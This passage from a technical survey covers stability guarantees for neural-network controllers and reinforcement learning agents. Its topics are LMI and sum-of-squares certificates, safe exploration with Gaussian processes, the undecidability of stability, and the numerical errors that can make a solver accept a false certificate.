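| Training V and the controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The certified region for the L2 gain is 78 times as large as with the LMI test. Most of the improvement comes from the verifier, which made the region 51 times as large with the same controller and V. Training the controller and V enlarged it by a further 52 per cent. The LMI test used a fixed P, and optimizing P to enlarge the region, as Yin and colleagues do, might narrow the gap.

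The areas count a pendulum state as certified if that state, paired with some internal state of the controller, lies in the region. The certified area may therefore be smaller for a controller whose internal state always starts at zero. As before, proving convergence to the equilibrium itself requires a separate local analysis near the origin.

Training maximizes the certified region and includes no reward for performance. The experiments therefore don't show how much enlarging the region reduces reward, or whether the method would achieve a higher reward than projection.

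### When the network is in the plant model

Sometimes the neural network models the plant, and the engineer has to design the controller. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, consider models with products of state and action and with fixed neural networks that take the action as input. They treat each product as an uncertain gain times the action. The controller can measure this gain because it depends only on the state.

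For example, in x⁺ = 1.2x + u + 0.5xu, the effect of the action u depends on x. The controller u = −x − 0.5xu has u on both sides, and solving for it gives u = −x/(1 + 0.5x). This cancels the product xu and leaves the loop x⁺ = 0.2x. Shah and Cortés find gains like the −1 and −0.5 in this controller by solving LMIs once, before the controller runs. Their controller also uses the internal signals of the plant model's networks.

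The example has four states and two inputs, and each network has two layers of ten ReLU neurons. For the learned model, the certificate covers an ellipsoid inside a ball of radius 0.08.

### Choosing between reward, flexibility and region

None of these experiments measures both reward and certified region, but they do show each method's drawbacks. Projection mainly reduces reward, by about 25 per cent for the disk margin, and can make larger networks harder to train. Adversarial training gives a much larger certified region than the LMI test, but verification takes minutes or hours instead of seconds. Youla parameterizations can keep almost all of a network's flexibility when the model is accurate, but lose some as the model's errors grow.

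| Method | Main requirement | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Projection with SDPs | A linear model with uncertain blocks | Networks with tens of neurons that must meet a specified gain or margin |
| Youla parameterization with a REN | A stabilizing controller and a good observer | Long training runs or large networks, with an accurate model |
| Correcting each action | The full state, a known V and time to solve a small problem at each step | Adding a guarantee without restricting the network's design |
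| Adversarial training | A verifier that can handle the plant | Plants with few states and strong nonlinearities, where the region matters most |
| LMI design for bilinear models | A learned model with fixed networks | Local stabilization when the controller itself needs no training |

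## What can be guaranteed for a reinforcement learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent adjusts its *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, to earn as much *reward* as possible. Control engineers usually minimize a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. A cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, so later costs count less. The agent also has to try actions that its current policy would not choose, which is called *exploration*.

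A stability guarantee for such an agent can mean three different things:

- The final policy is stable. Training is over and the weights are fixed.
- Every policy during learning is stable, even if the weights change while the loop is running.
- Data collection is safe. No exploratory action takes the state to a place from which the current policy cannot bring it back.

The earlier certificates for policy-gradient controllers, such as the one for the pendulum, cover only the final policy. A robot whose final policy is stable may still have fallen many times during training. A stable policy also does not guarantee safe exploration, because exploratory actions deviate from the policy.

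### High reward without stability

Long and colleagues illustrate the gap between reward and stability with the unstable plant x⁺ = 2x + u and the cost x² + u². The lowest possible discounted cost from a state x is the *optimal value* J(x). Here it equals px², where p solves

p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp)

The optimal action is u = −2γp/(1 + γp)·x, which gives the loop x⁺ = 2x/(1 + γp). This loop is stable exactly when γp > 1. At the limit γp = 1, the equation gives p = 3 and therefore γ = 1/3, so the optimal policy is stable only for discount factors above 1/3.

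For γ = 0.2, the optimal policy is u = −0.62x, under which the state grows by 38 per cent at every step. Its total discounted cost is 2.24x². The controller u = −1.5x halves the state at every step but has a cost of 3.42x², and every linear controller that stabilizes the loop has a cost above 2.5x². Better training would therefore bring the agent closer to an unstable policy. Stabilizing the plant requires a large action now, while most of the cost of leaving it unstable comes later and is heavily discounted.

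A common remedy for instability is to raise the discount factor, since a value close enough to 1 guarantees stability for linear plants with quadratic costs. But a small increase can also destabilize a stable loop. In *Discounted LQR*, De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give a two-state plant that is unstable under its optimal policy only for discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, so raising the factor from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the loop unstable.

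In *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, Quan (2026) proposes making stability the main objective of learning and optimality a secondary one.

### From a value function to a Lyapunov function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function along with the policy, and it is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. The value of a state is the cost ℓ of the current step plus γ times the value of the next state. Rearranging this gives

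J(x⁺) − J(x) = ((1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ)/γ

J falls by ℓ at every step when there is no discounting (γ = 1), but with discounting it falls only where ℓ is greater than (1 − γ)J(x).

One way to ensure this is to design the cost around it. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a *control Lyapunov function*, a function V that some available action can always reduce at a given rate. The cost is

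ℓ = βV(x) + ρ·max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + λV(x))

The second term penalizes any action that reduces V by less than the fraction λ. A policy that always avoids this penalty accumulates at most βV(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)), so J(x) is no higher than that. Therefore (1 − γ)J(x) is less than βV(x), and so less than ℓ. J then falls at every step, however small γ is. This argument applies to the optimal policy, which training only approximates.

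For an ordinary cost, a 2017 test by Romain Postoyan and co-authors adds a quadratic term to J and uses an LMI to check that the sum decreases. For x⁺ = 2x + u, this one-step test proves stability only for γ above 0.809. The test is conservative because it does not use the policy's actual gain. It replaces J(x) with the undiscounted value, 4.24x², and ignores the cost of the action, so it requires 4.24(1 − γ)/γ < 1, which gives the 0.809 threshold. The choice of Lyapunov function does not cause the conservatism, because with one state J is a multiple of x² and decreases whenever the loop is stable.

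De Brusse and colleagues derive a sharper condition, which gives exactly γ > 1/3 for this plant. For their two-state plant, the sharper condition proves stability for γ from 0.30 up to 1, while an earlier condition proves it only from 0.97. They also give a necessary and sufficient condition, which adds to J a quadratic term that can be negative in some directions.

Long and colleagues call a function that meets their multi-step condition a *generalized Lyapunov function*. They report that the limit for x⁺ = 2x + u falls from 0.809 to 0.623 with weights of 0.77 and 0.23 on the next two steps, and approaches 1/3 with more steps.

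The printed inequalities for two or more steps are too weak to prove stability. With all the weight on the second step, they have a solution that would certify every γ above 0.05, including γ = 0.2, for which the loop diverges. The loop is stable for γ above 0.623, but these inequalities do not prove it.

### Sampled checks and formal proofs

For nonlinear plants, Long and colleagues start with a trained policy and its learned value function J, and construct

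V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β|x|²

where φ is an additional neural network and β is a small positive number. Another network chooses the weights for the next M steps, which can differ from state to state. Training adjusts both networks to remove violations of the multi-step condition at sampled states, while the policy stays fixed.

One test is a pendulum whose motor supplies at most a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The policy has to swing it back and forth to build up momentum, so a function that falls at every step is hard to find. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 test states for policies from three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. With M = 20, the condition also held at all one million test states for two policies that control a cart swinging up a pole. A third policy failed to stabilize the cart from some starting states.

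These results are strong evidence but not proof, because the condition may fail at states between the samples. The tests also exclude a ball around the equilibrium, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart.

None of the reinforcement learning policies in Long and colleagues' paper has a formal proof. The formally verified regions reported earlier are for small networks with eight neurons per layer, which were trained together with their Lyapunov functions instead of by reinforcement learning.

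*ContractionPPO* (2026) applies a related idea to a four-legged robot. It trains a walking policy together with a *contraction metric*, a measure of distance under which neighbouring trajectories converge at a set rate. A proof again requires checking this condition throughout a region.

### Stability while the weights change

If an agent's weights change during a run, certifying each policy separately does not guarantee stability. For the two-state plant x⁺ = u, the earlier controllers K = [0, 4; 0, 0] and K = [0, 0; 4, 0] are each stabilizing. But if the agent alternates between them, the state (0, 1) becomes (4, 0), then (0, 16), and keeps growing. A stability proof for a learning agent has to cover such changes, or the agent has to make them only between runs.

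Robust control offers a way to keep a feedback loop stable while a reinforcement learning agent learns. More aggressive controllers generally perform better but are closer to instability, as Kretchmar (2000) describes in *A synthesis of reinforcement learning and robust control theory*. *Robust reinforcement learning control* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) replaces the nonlinear and time-varying parts of a network with uncertain blocks, so that the loop stays stable even during learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability* (Anderson, Young and colleagues) places the agent in parallel with an engineered controller and uses one integral quadratic constraint (IQC) for tanh and another for the changing weights. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Anderson, Young and colleagues, 2007)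 extends the work to networks with memory.

These methods need the network's exact weights and must recompute a safe range for them as learning proceeds. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this becomes intractable for large networks. They instead limit the policy's partial derivatives, regardless of the network's size. For every action i and observation j, the rate at which the action changes with the observation must stay between aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ.

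To turn these limits into quadratic constraints, they change the observations from zero to their current values one at a time. Each change contributes an amount qᵢⱼ to action i, and the contributions add up to the whole action. By the mean value theorem, qᵢⱼ lies between aᵢⱼxⱼ and bᵢⱼxⱼ, so

(qᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼxⱼ)(bᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0

This is the sector constraint from the basic test, applied to each pair of action and observation instead of each neuron. It is more informative than a single Lipschitz constant because it can show that an action does not depend on an observation or responds to it mostly in one direction.

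The plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and an uncertain block can represent its nonlinear part. The action is u = π(x) + e, where e is the exploration signal. An SDP looks for P and nonnegative weights λᵢⱼ such that, with V = x'Px,

dV/dt + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼxⱼ)(bᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) < G|e|² − |x|²/G

for all nonzero (x, q, e). The sum is nonnegative, so dropping it and integrating over time shows that the energy of the state is at most G² times the energy of the exploration signal. This means that the loop has an L2 gain of at most G. For a fixed G the inequality is an LMI, so Jin and Lavaei start with a small G and raise it until a solution exists.

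The guarantee also holds when the policy's weights change, as long as its derivatives stay within the limits at every instant. This is because the proof uses the constraint only at the current moment, and the same V works for every function that satisfies it. A Zames-Falb multiplier could not describe the policy here, since it is valid only for a function that never changes.

For example, suppose dx/dt = −x + π(x) + e and the slope of π stays between −3 and 0.9. When e = 0, the state moves towards zero at a rate of at least 0.1|x|. The gain from e to x is therefore at most 10, however the agent changes π within these limits. A small-gain test would require π to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, but here it can be as high as 3.

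### The flight and power-grid tests

Jin and Lavaei tested the method on four aircraft that must fly in formation and on the New England power grid, where ten generators must return to their normal frequencies after a disturbance. The flight model has 15 states. Each aircraft or generator has its own policy and receives only some of the measurements. The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant they could certify for the policies.

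| Information about the policies | Flight formation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each policy receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the main direction of each response | 2.5 | 1.1 |

In an example run, the learned policies reduced the cost from the initial stabilizing controllers' 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. On the grid, agents without limits on their derivatives at first did slightly better than agents with limits. But their Lipschitz constants kept growing, and after about 500 training iterations their performance began to fall. They eventually lost all their gains and started to destabilize the grid.

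The third row of the table is less certain than the first two. The training program can enforce the limits in the first two rows by scaling down a network's weights whenever its Lipschitz constant is too high. The directions in the third row come from derivatives observed during training, but the theorem needs the limits to hold throughout the region, including at states the agent has not visited.

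The nonlinear parts of the models also rely on the assumption that the roll angles stay within 90 degrees and the differences between generator angles stay within 60 degrees, but the SDP does not prove that either condition holds.

### What a failed gradient test means

Jin and Lavaei also prove a converse for linear plants. If the loop is stable for every policy in a larger *surrogate* class, the SDP has a solution. In this class, each contribution qᵢⱼ can be any response within its sector, even if no single policy with bounded derivatives could produce all the contributions together. The proof also allows responses that depend on the whole signal instead of only its current value.

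The test is exact for the surrogate class, so a failed test means that some surrogate policy can destabilize the loop. The test can still be conservative for the original class, because failure does not show that a policy with bounded derivatives can destabilize the loop, or that the trained policy does.

The guarantee holds only if the plant is stable without the agent. An unstable plant, like both test systems, first needs another controller to stabilize it. The energy bound also assumes that the plant starts at rest and that the policy outputs zero at the equilibrium. If learning changes that output, the equilibrium moves and the bound no longer applies.

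The exploration signal must also have finite energy, so exploration has to die out. Many agents instead add random noise of a constant size at every step, which has infinite total energy. Dividing the energy bound by the length of the run still shows that the mean square of the state is at most G² times the mean square of the noise. For x⁺ = 0.9x + w, which has a gain of 10, noise with a mean square of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, while the true long-run mean square of the state is about 0.053 if the noise is independent.

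This bound does not establish convergence or limit the largest deviation. Normally distributed noise sometimes takes very large values, so the state will eventually leave any bounded region, including one where the certificate's assumptions hold. If the noise is instead limited to |w| ≤ 0.1, the interval |x| ≤ 1 is robustly invariant for this loop.

*Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) gives a similar result for discounted optimal policies in continuous time. If the cost is at least (ρ + η)V − d, where V is the value function, ρ is the discount rate, and η > 0 and d ≥ 0 are constants, then the average rate of change of V is at most −ηV + d, so V falls on average while it is above d/η. With persistent noise, d is generally positive, so the state is likely to stay near the equilibrium without converging to it.

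### Learning the plant without leaving the safe region

The gradient method needs a model of the plant before learning starts. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts with a rough model and improves it during learning. The model is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state for every state and action, along with a standard deviation that shrinks near past measurements.

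They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is always within β standard deviations of the prediction. This gives an upper limit on the Lyapunov function v at the next state. To prove that v decreases throughout a region, the algorithm checks a grid of states and requires the decrease at each one to exceed a margin. If every state is within τ of a grid point, the margin is

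τ·(Lᵥ·L_f·(L_π + 1) + Lᵥ)

where Lᵥ, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the plant and the policy. The margin covers the states between the grid points.

For example, suppose v = |x| and the model predicts x⁺ = 0.8x with an error of at most 0.05. With L_f = 2, L_π = 1 and τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.05. The test passes where 0.8|x| + 0.05 < |x| − 0.05, which means |x| > 0.5. If more data reduces the error to 0.01, it passes where |x| > 0.3. A finer grid also helps by reducing the margin, but the test always fails close to zero, where v is smaller than the margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the initial policy already stabilizes the system in a small region around zero.

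The certified region is a sublevel set v ≤ c. The agent can try an action if the upper bound on v at the next state is at most c, even if the action moves the state away from the equilibrium. The current policy can then bring the state back. Among the allowed experiments, the algorithm chooses the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The new data improves the model, which can enlarge the region and allow more experiments.

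Under further assumptions, including a known limit on the size of the model error, three statements provably hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction, no experiment takes the system out of that true region, and after finitely many measurements the agent has explored at least as much as an idealized learner that knows v at the next state to within a set accuracy. The probability applies to whether the model's limits hold, and if they do, every trajectory from the certified region converges.

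In a simulation, the initial model of a pendulum had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, a policy with two layers of 32 ReLU neurons had improved and had a larger certified region. The pendulum never fell. However, the practical algorithm sets β to 2 because the theoretical value is very conservative. This gives high confidence at each state separately but not at all states together. If each limit held with probability 95 per cent, about 500 of 10,000 limits would be expected to fail. The practical version also drops the guarantee about exploration. For plants with many states, the grid becomes too large.

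Recent work develops this approach further:

- *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to filter out unsafe actions. If no action is provably safe, the agent explores to find one before it leaves the safe set. With fast enough sampling, it stays safe with high probability.
- *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves that the model and the region where the agent can safely explore improve together until neither can improve the other.
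- *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also models the plant with Gaussian processes, and updates them after each episode with all the data from earlier episodes.

Another option is to certify every policy before it collects data, for example by projection during training. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) reports an IQC certificate for each of six steering policies, including those that collected data for further training. These policies learned by imitation rather than from rewards, but the same check could apply to a reinforcement learning agent.

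### Guarantees from trajectories alone

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, use no model of the plant. They record M runs of T steps each and train a function L that acts as a Lyapunov function. If L falls by enough on average over the recorded steps, their theorem implies that the mean squared distance from the equilibrium tends to zero. The probability that this conclusion is correct approaches 1 as M and T grow. The theorem assumes that the distribution of states converges at a known minimum rate. In cart-pole simulations, their algorithm stabilized the system better than a baseline.

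However, the theorem's conditions seem impossible to meet. The changes in L over a run of T steps add up to the difference between its last and first values, so if L never exceeds L_max, its average fall per step is at most L_max/T. But extending the result to an infinite run requires allowing for an error of at least 2L_max/T^(1−a), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the distribution settles. This error is always larger than the greatest possible average fall. The theorem therefore does not explain why the algorithm works well, though the simulations may still show that it does.

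### What the guarantees leave out

Most of these guarantees apply to one equilibrium, so a new goal generally needs a new proof. Policies that act on camera images cannot be certified either, because the proofs require a formula for how each observation depends on the state. Contact is difficult because a robot's velocity can jump when its foot hits the ground, which violates the assumption that small changes in the state have small effects. Wear or a heavier load can also invalidate a certificate unless the model allows for it. The last column of the table lists further gaps.

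| Method | What is certified | Model knowledge needed | Largest system shown | Also not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Lyapunov function for a trained policy (Long and colleagues) | No formal proof; the condition held at every sampled state | A simulator | Cart and pole, 4 states | States between samples and near the equilibrium |
| Controller and Lyapunov function trained together (Long and colleagues) | A region of attraction for the final controller | Exact equations | Quadrotor, 6 states | Policies from standard reinforcement learning |
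| Limits on the policy's derivatives (Jin and Lavaei) | A finite L2 gain, even while the weights change | A stable linear model with limits on the nonlinear part | Power grid, 10 generators | Convergence under persistent noise |
| Gaussian process model (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | A region of attraction and safe data collection, with high probability | A rough model, Lipschitz constants and a limit on the model error | Pendulum, 2 states | Plants with many states |
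| Recorded trajectories (Han and colleagues) | Mean-square stability with a stated probability, but under conditions that seem impossible to meet | No equations, but an assumed settling rate | Cart and pole, 4 states | Safety while collecting the data |

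## Reading a failed test and checking a passed one

When a solver finds no P and Λ, the loop may be unstable or the test may be too weak. When it does find them, the proof may still be wrong, because the solver works with rounded numbers and the real loop differs from the model.

### Finding the cause of a failure

An LMI test can fail because of an unstable loop, loose constraints, too large a box, too simple a Lyapunov function or solver trouble. A few quick checks can distinguish most of these causes. For example, suppose the sector test has failed on the box |x| ≤ 2 for the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x), with −tanh(x) written as tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x).

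1. Linearize at the equilibrium. An eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value proves that the equilibrium is unstable, and the search for a certificate can stop. Here the slope at zero is 0.2, so zero is exponentially stable and only the size of the region is in doubt.
2. Look for a second equilibrium or a periodic orbit. No trajectory on either one converges, so the certified region has to exclude them. The other equilibria of this loop are at about ±5.0, too far out to explain a failure at 2.
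3. Replace each neuron with a fixed gain from its sector. For |x| ≤ 2 the gains lie between 0.48 and 1. Gains of 1 and 0.48 give x⁺ = (1.2 + 1 − 0.96)x = 1.24x, which diverges. The constraints therefore allow an unstable loop, and no Lyapunov function of any kind can pass a test that uses only these constraints. The true loop may still be stable. If all fixed gains give stable loops, that proves nothing either, because Kalman's conjecture is false.
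4. Shrink the box. For |x| ≤ 1.5 the smallest gain is 0.60 and the worst combination is 0.99, so the test passes.
5. Enlarge the multiplier class. Adding the slope restriction between the two neurons raises the limit from 1.51 to 5.0, which shows that loose constraints caused the failure.

If a tanh network has no biases and its linearized loop is exponentially stable, the test must pass for some small box. If it never does, the likely cause is a programming error or a solver problem. If the fixed gains are all stable and larger multiplier classes don't help, the next thing to try is a richer V, such as one that compares states two steps apart.

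With one state variable, the second check can settle whether the loop is stable. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues prove in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* that a continuous loop x⁺ = f(x) with f(0) = 0 is globally asymptotically stable exactly when f(x) < x and f(f(x)) < x for every x > 0, with both inequalities reversed for x < 0. The theorem also holds on an interval that f maps into itself. In both cases, only other equilibria and two-step oscillations can prevent convergence.

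A solver status of "infeasible" should come with a proof, and the third check provides one. At x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.482, the next state is 1.236, so V rises for every P > 0. The sector terms are nonnegative for all nonnegative weights, so the increase in V plus these terms is positive, and no P and Λ satisfy the LMI. If the solver instead stopped at an iteration limit or reported numerical problems, the test is inconclusive, and rescaling the state variables may help.

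### Why no test can settle every case

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm always stops with the right answer. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues study the loop x⁺ = sat(Ax), where sat clips every entry to the range from −1 to 1. They prove that deciding whether zero is globally asymptotically stable, given a square matrix A of rational numbers, is undecidable. Local stability is easy to decide because the loop is x⁺ = Ax near zero, so the eigenvalues of A determine whether it is stable there.

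Their work on piecewise affine systems shows that such problems are hard because a simple loop can simulate a computer. A *counter machine* runs a finite program that raises or lowers two counters and checks whether they are zero. The construction represents a counter value w by any number from 1 − 1/2ʷ up to 1 − 1/2ʷ⁺¹, so 0.6 stands for 1 and 0.8 for 2. Adding 1 to the counter halves the number's distance from 1, and subtracting 1 doubles it. The construction stores the current line of the program as a whole number added to one of the two states, and it sends both states to zero when the machine halts. Every trajectory then reaches zero if and only if the machine halts from every possible configuration, which no algorithm can decide.

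This loop has two states, and its update rule is discontinuous between pieces. Blondel and colleagues prove undecidability for continuous piecewise affine loops with three states. They leave open the continuous case with two states and the discontinuous case with one.

The same problem arises with neural controllers, because two ReLU neurons can reproduce each saturation: sat(v) = max(0, v + 1) − max(0, v − 1) − 1. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) uses this to prove that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers. Therefore, no algorithm can compute from the weights an upper bound on the size of the sum-of-squares certificate the loop might need. If one could, a program could decide stability by trying every size up to that bound.

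Stability remains undecidable if the network is replaced with the model predictive controller it imitates. Löfberg (2026) shows this in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, using the plant x⁺ = 2Ax + u and a controller that looks one step ahead. The controller minimizes |u|² + |x⁺|² while keeping every entry of x⁺ between −1 and 1. Substituting u = x⁺ − 2Ax turns the objective into 2|x⁺ − Ax|² plus a constant, so the best next state is sat(Ax), which is Ax with each entry clipped to that range. The problem is still undecidable when the starting states are limited to the box from −1 to 1, because every trajectory enters that box after one step.

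In 1976, Vladimir Arnold asked whether stability is decidable for differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, obtained the result in the title using ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, then proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for every odd degree from 3 upwards, given enough states. The proof checker Lean has verified their main theorem.

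Reachability can be just as hard. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether the loop reaches a target set, even when the plant is trivial, the ReLU controller has integer weights and there is only one starting state.

A search can still confirm every stable loop of the form x⁺ = sat(Ax). It first checks the eigenvalues of A, then computes successive images of the box from −1 to 1 until one lies strictly inside the box. From then on the loop never saturates, so it converges. A second search can look for nonzero periodic orbits of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. If every loop that isn't globally asymptotically stable had such an orbit, running both searches in parallel would decide every case. No algorithm can do that, so some loops that aren't globally asymptotically stable must have no such orbit, and both searches run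 forever on them.

Even one nonlinearity can make the problem hard. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, consider

x⁺ = (A₀ + ν(c'x)A₁)x

where ν is a fixed, nonconstant function whose values stay between its limits at minus and plus infinity, such as a sigmoid. Deciding asymptotic stability for these systems is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, the running time of any algorithm for it must grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the problem. The result also covers loops that switch between two matrices when the state crosses a plane.

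These theorems concern algorithms that must handle every case, but many particular cases are easy. For example, if A is symmetric, its eigenvalues determine whether x⁺ = sat(Ax) is globally stable. Tolerating small numerical errors helps with some bounded versions of stability problems, but *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that the unbounded versions generally remain undecidable.

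### How a solver can accept a false certificate

SDP solvers stop when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, typically around 10⁻⁸. The loop x⁺ = 1.000000001x diverges, but with P = 1, A'PA − P is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a solver with that tolerance can accept it as satisfying A'PA − P ≤ 0. Writing "<" instead of "≤" doesn't help, because solvers treat the two alike. Requiring A'PA − P ≤ −10⁻⁶ prevents this error, because no positive P comes within 10⁻⁸ of satisfying it.

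The size of the margin means little without the size of P, because multiplying P and Λ by 1,000 also multiplies the margin by 1,000 without changing the proof. A margin of 10⁻⁶ is comfortable if the entries of P are near 1, but numerical error could exceed it if they are near a million.

Rounding can also mislead the program that checks the answer. Consider

M = [1, 1.00000001; 1.00000001, 1.00000002]

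A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with a positive diagonal is positive definite exactly when its determinant is positive. The exact determinant is 1.00000002 − 1.0000000200000001 = −10⁻¹⁶, so M has a negative eigenvalue. In standard double precision, the same calculation gives about +2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, because the computer rounds the entries when it stores them. The program therefore accepts M as positive definite.

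The consequences can be much larger than the rounding errors. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, shows a program that starts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5² and repeatedly replaces x₁ with x₁x₂ and then x₂ with −x₁. A numerical solver proposed that the following polynomial always stays nonnegative:

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

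A calculator is enough to refute this. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, the two numbers both have an absolute value of 1.12 after one step, 1.26 after two and 1.59 after three, when p is about −2.4. Roux cautions that numerical optimization can give incorrect results like this one without any warning.

*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) describes a similar case with a *barrier certificate*, a function whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. Numerical error made the certificate false, although the solver reported no numerical problems. Sum-of-squares proofs are especially vulnerable to such errors. Monniaux (2009) shows in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* that translating polynomial inequalities into semidefinite programs generally produces degenerate problems, which numerical methods handle poorly.

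### Rechecking the numbers

A separate program can check the solver's P and Λ. Floating-point numbers are fractions, so the program can compute the LMI's matrix exactly if the weights and the entries of the plant matrices are also fractions. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) checks that such matrices are positive semidefinite by computing all their *principal minors*, the determinants left after deleting matching rows and columns. This needs only addition and multiplication, but a matrix with 66 rows has 2⁶⁶ − 1 principal minors. Proving the strict inequality is much easier because only the 66 minors from the top left corner have to be positive.

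Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can also give a proof if the check allows for rounding error. *Cholesky factorization* writes a matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose, and fails if the matrix is clearly not positive definite. As *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019) explains, success in floating point proves only that the matrix plus a small multiple of the identity is positive semidefinite. Subtracting that multiple before factorizing corrects for this. For a 66-row matrix with diagonal entries near 1, subtracting less than 10⁻¹² times the identity is enough, so a margin of 10⁻⁶ leaves ample room.

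The program must also account for rounding when it forms the matrix. Interval arithmetic does this if the program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Quantities such as the sector limit tanh(r)/r, which is not a rational number, need the same treatment.

Sum-of-squares certificates are harder to repair because they contain equations between polynomials, and rounding any coefficient can break an equation. *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) replaces the solver's matrices with nearby rational matrices that satisfy the equations exactly. *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) subtracts a small sum of squares from the polynomial, finds an approximate decomposition of the rest, and uses the subtracted part to absorb the error. This works only if the polynomial is still a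 sum of squares after the subtraction.

Solving the whole SDP in unlimited precision avoids the repair, but this is practical only for small problems, according to *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019). In *ValidSDP* (2023), Martin-Dorel and Roux instead check polynomial inequalities inside the proof assistant Coq, using floating-point calculations because they take less computation than exact fractions.

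### Differences between the model and the machine

A stability proof can be correct for a model that doesn't match the real loop, and the time step is a common source of the mismatch. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = x + u, and the controller sets u = −4.5x every 0.5 seconds and holds u constant in between. The simple approximation used for the pendulum gives x⁺ = x + 0.5(x − 4.5x) = −0.75x, which is stable. If the controller acted continuously, the loop would be dx/dt = −3.5x, which is also stable. But solving the plant's equation exactly over each half second gives x⁺ = −1.27x, so the real loop diverges.

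The error can also go the other way. The ARCH pendulum controller, for example, reached its target in time only when it acted in discrete steps. Using the exact solution over one step removes the approximation error for a linear plant, and an uncertain block can account for it in a nonlinear one. Even then, a discrete-time proof does not cover the state between steps.

Delay has a similar effect. The sector test certifies x⁺ = 0.9x − k tanh(x) for k up to 1.9, but if each action arrives one step late, the linearized loop is stable only for k below 1. At k = 1.5, the certificate is valid for the loop without delay, but small oscillations grow once the one-step delay is included.

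Rounding in the deployed network can prevent the state from converging to zero without causing much harm. If the controller in x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x) rounds its output to the nearest multiple of 1/127, as an 8-bit output might, it outputs zero whenever |x| is below about 0.004. The state then grows by 20 per cent per step, so zero is unstable. But the rounding error acts like a disturbance of at most 1/254, and trajectories that start well inside the original region still end up within about 0.005 of zero. The loop is therefore ultimately bounded but not asymptotically stable.

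A constant disturbance, such as a sensor offset or an unmodeled load, can remove the equilibrium instead of just moving it. In the same loop, a constant disturbance above 0.606 leaves no equilibrium near zero, and a trajectory that starts at zero diverges.

Many controllers also receive an observer's estimate of the state instead of the state itself. Suppose x = 4.5, which is inside the region of attraction |x| < 5.0, but the observer's initial estimate is zero. The controller's first action is then zero, and the state moves to 5.4. No action between −1 and 1 can bring it back from there, however quickly the estimate improves. A certificate for such a loop has to treat the estimate as part of the state.

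### How the methods scale

Computation time depends on different quantities in different methods. In the basic sector LMI, the numbers of rows and unknowns both grow with the number of neurons, so a general-purpose solver takes roughly 16 times as long when the neurons double. With one stored value per neuron, P grows too, and the factor is closer to 64. The table collects examples from 2025 and 2026. The times come from different computers and are for different guarantees, so only large differences are informative.

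| Method | What mainly drives the cost | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
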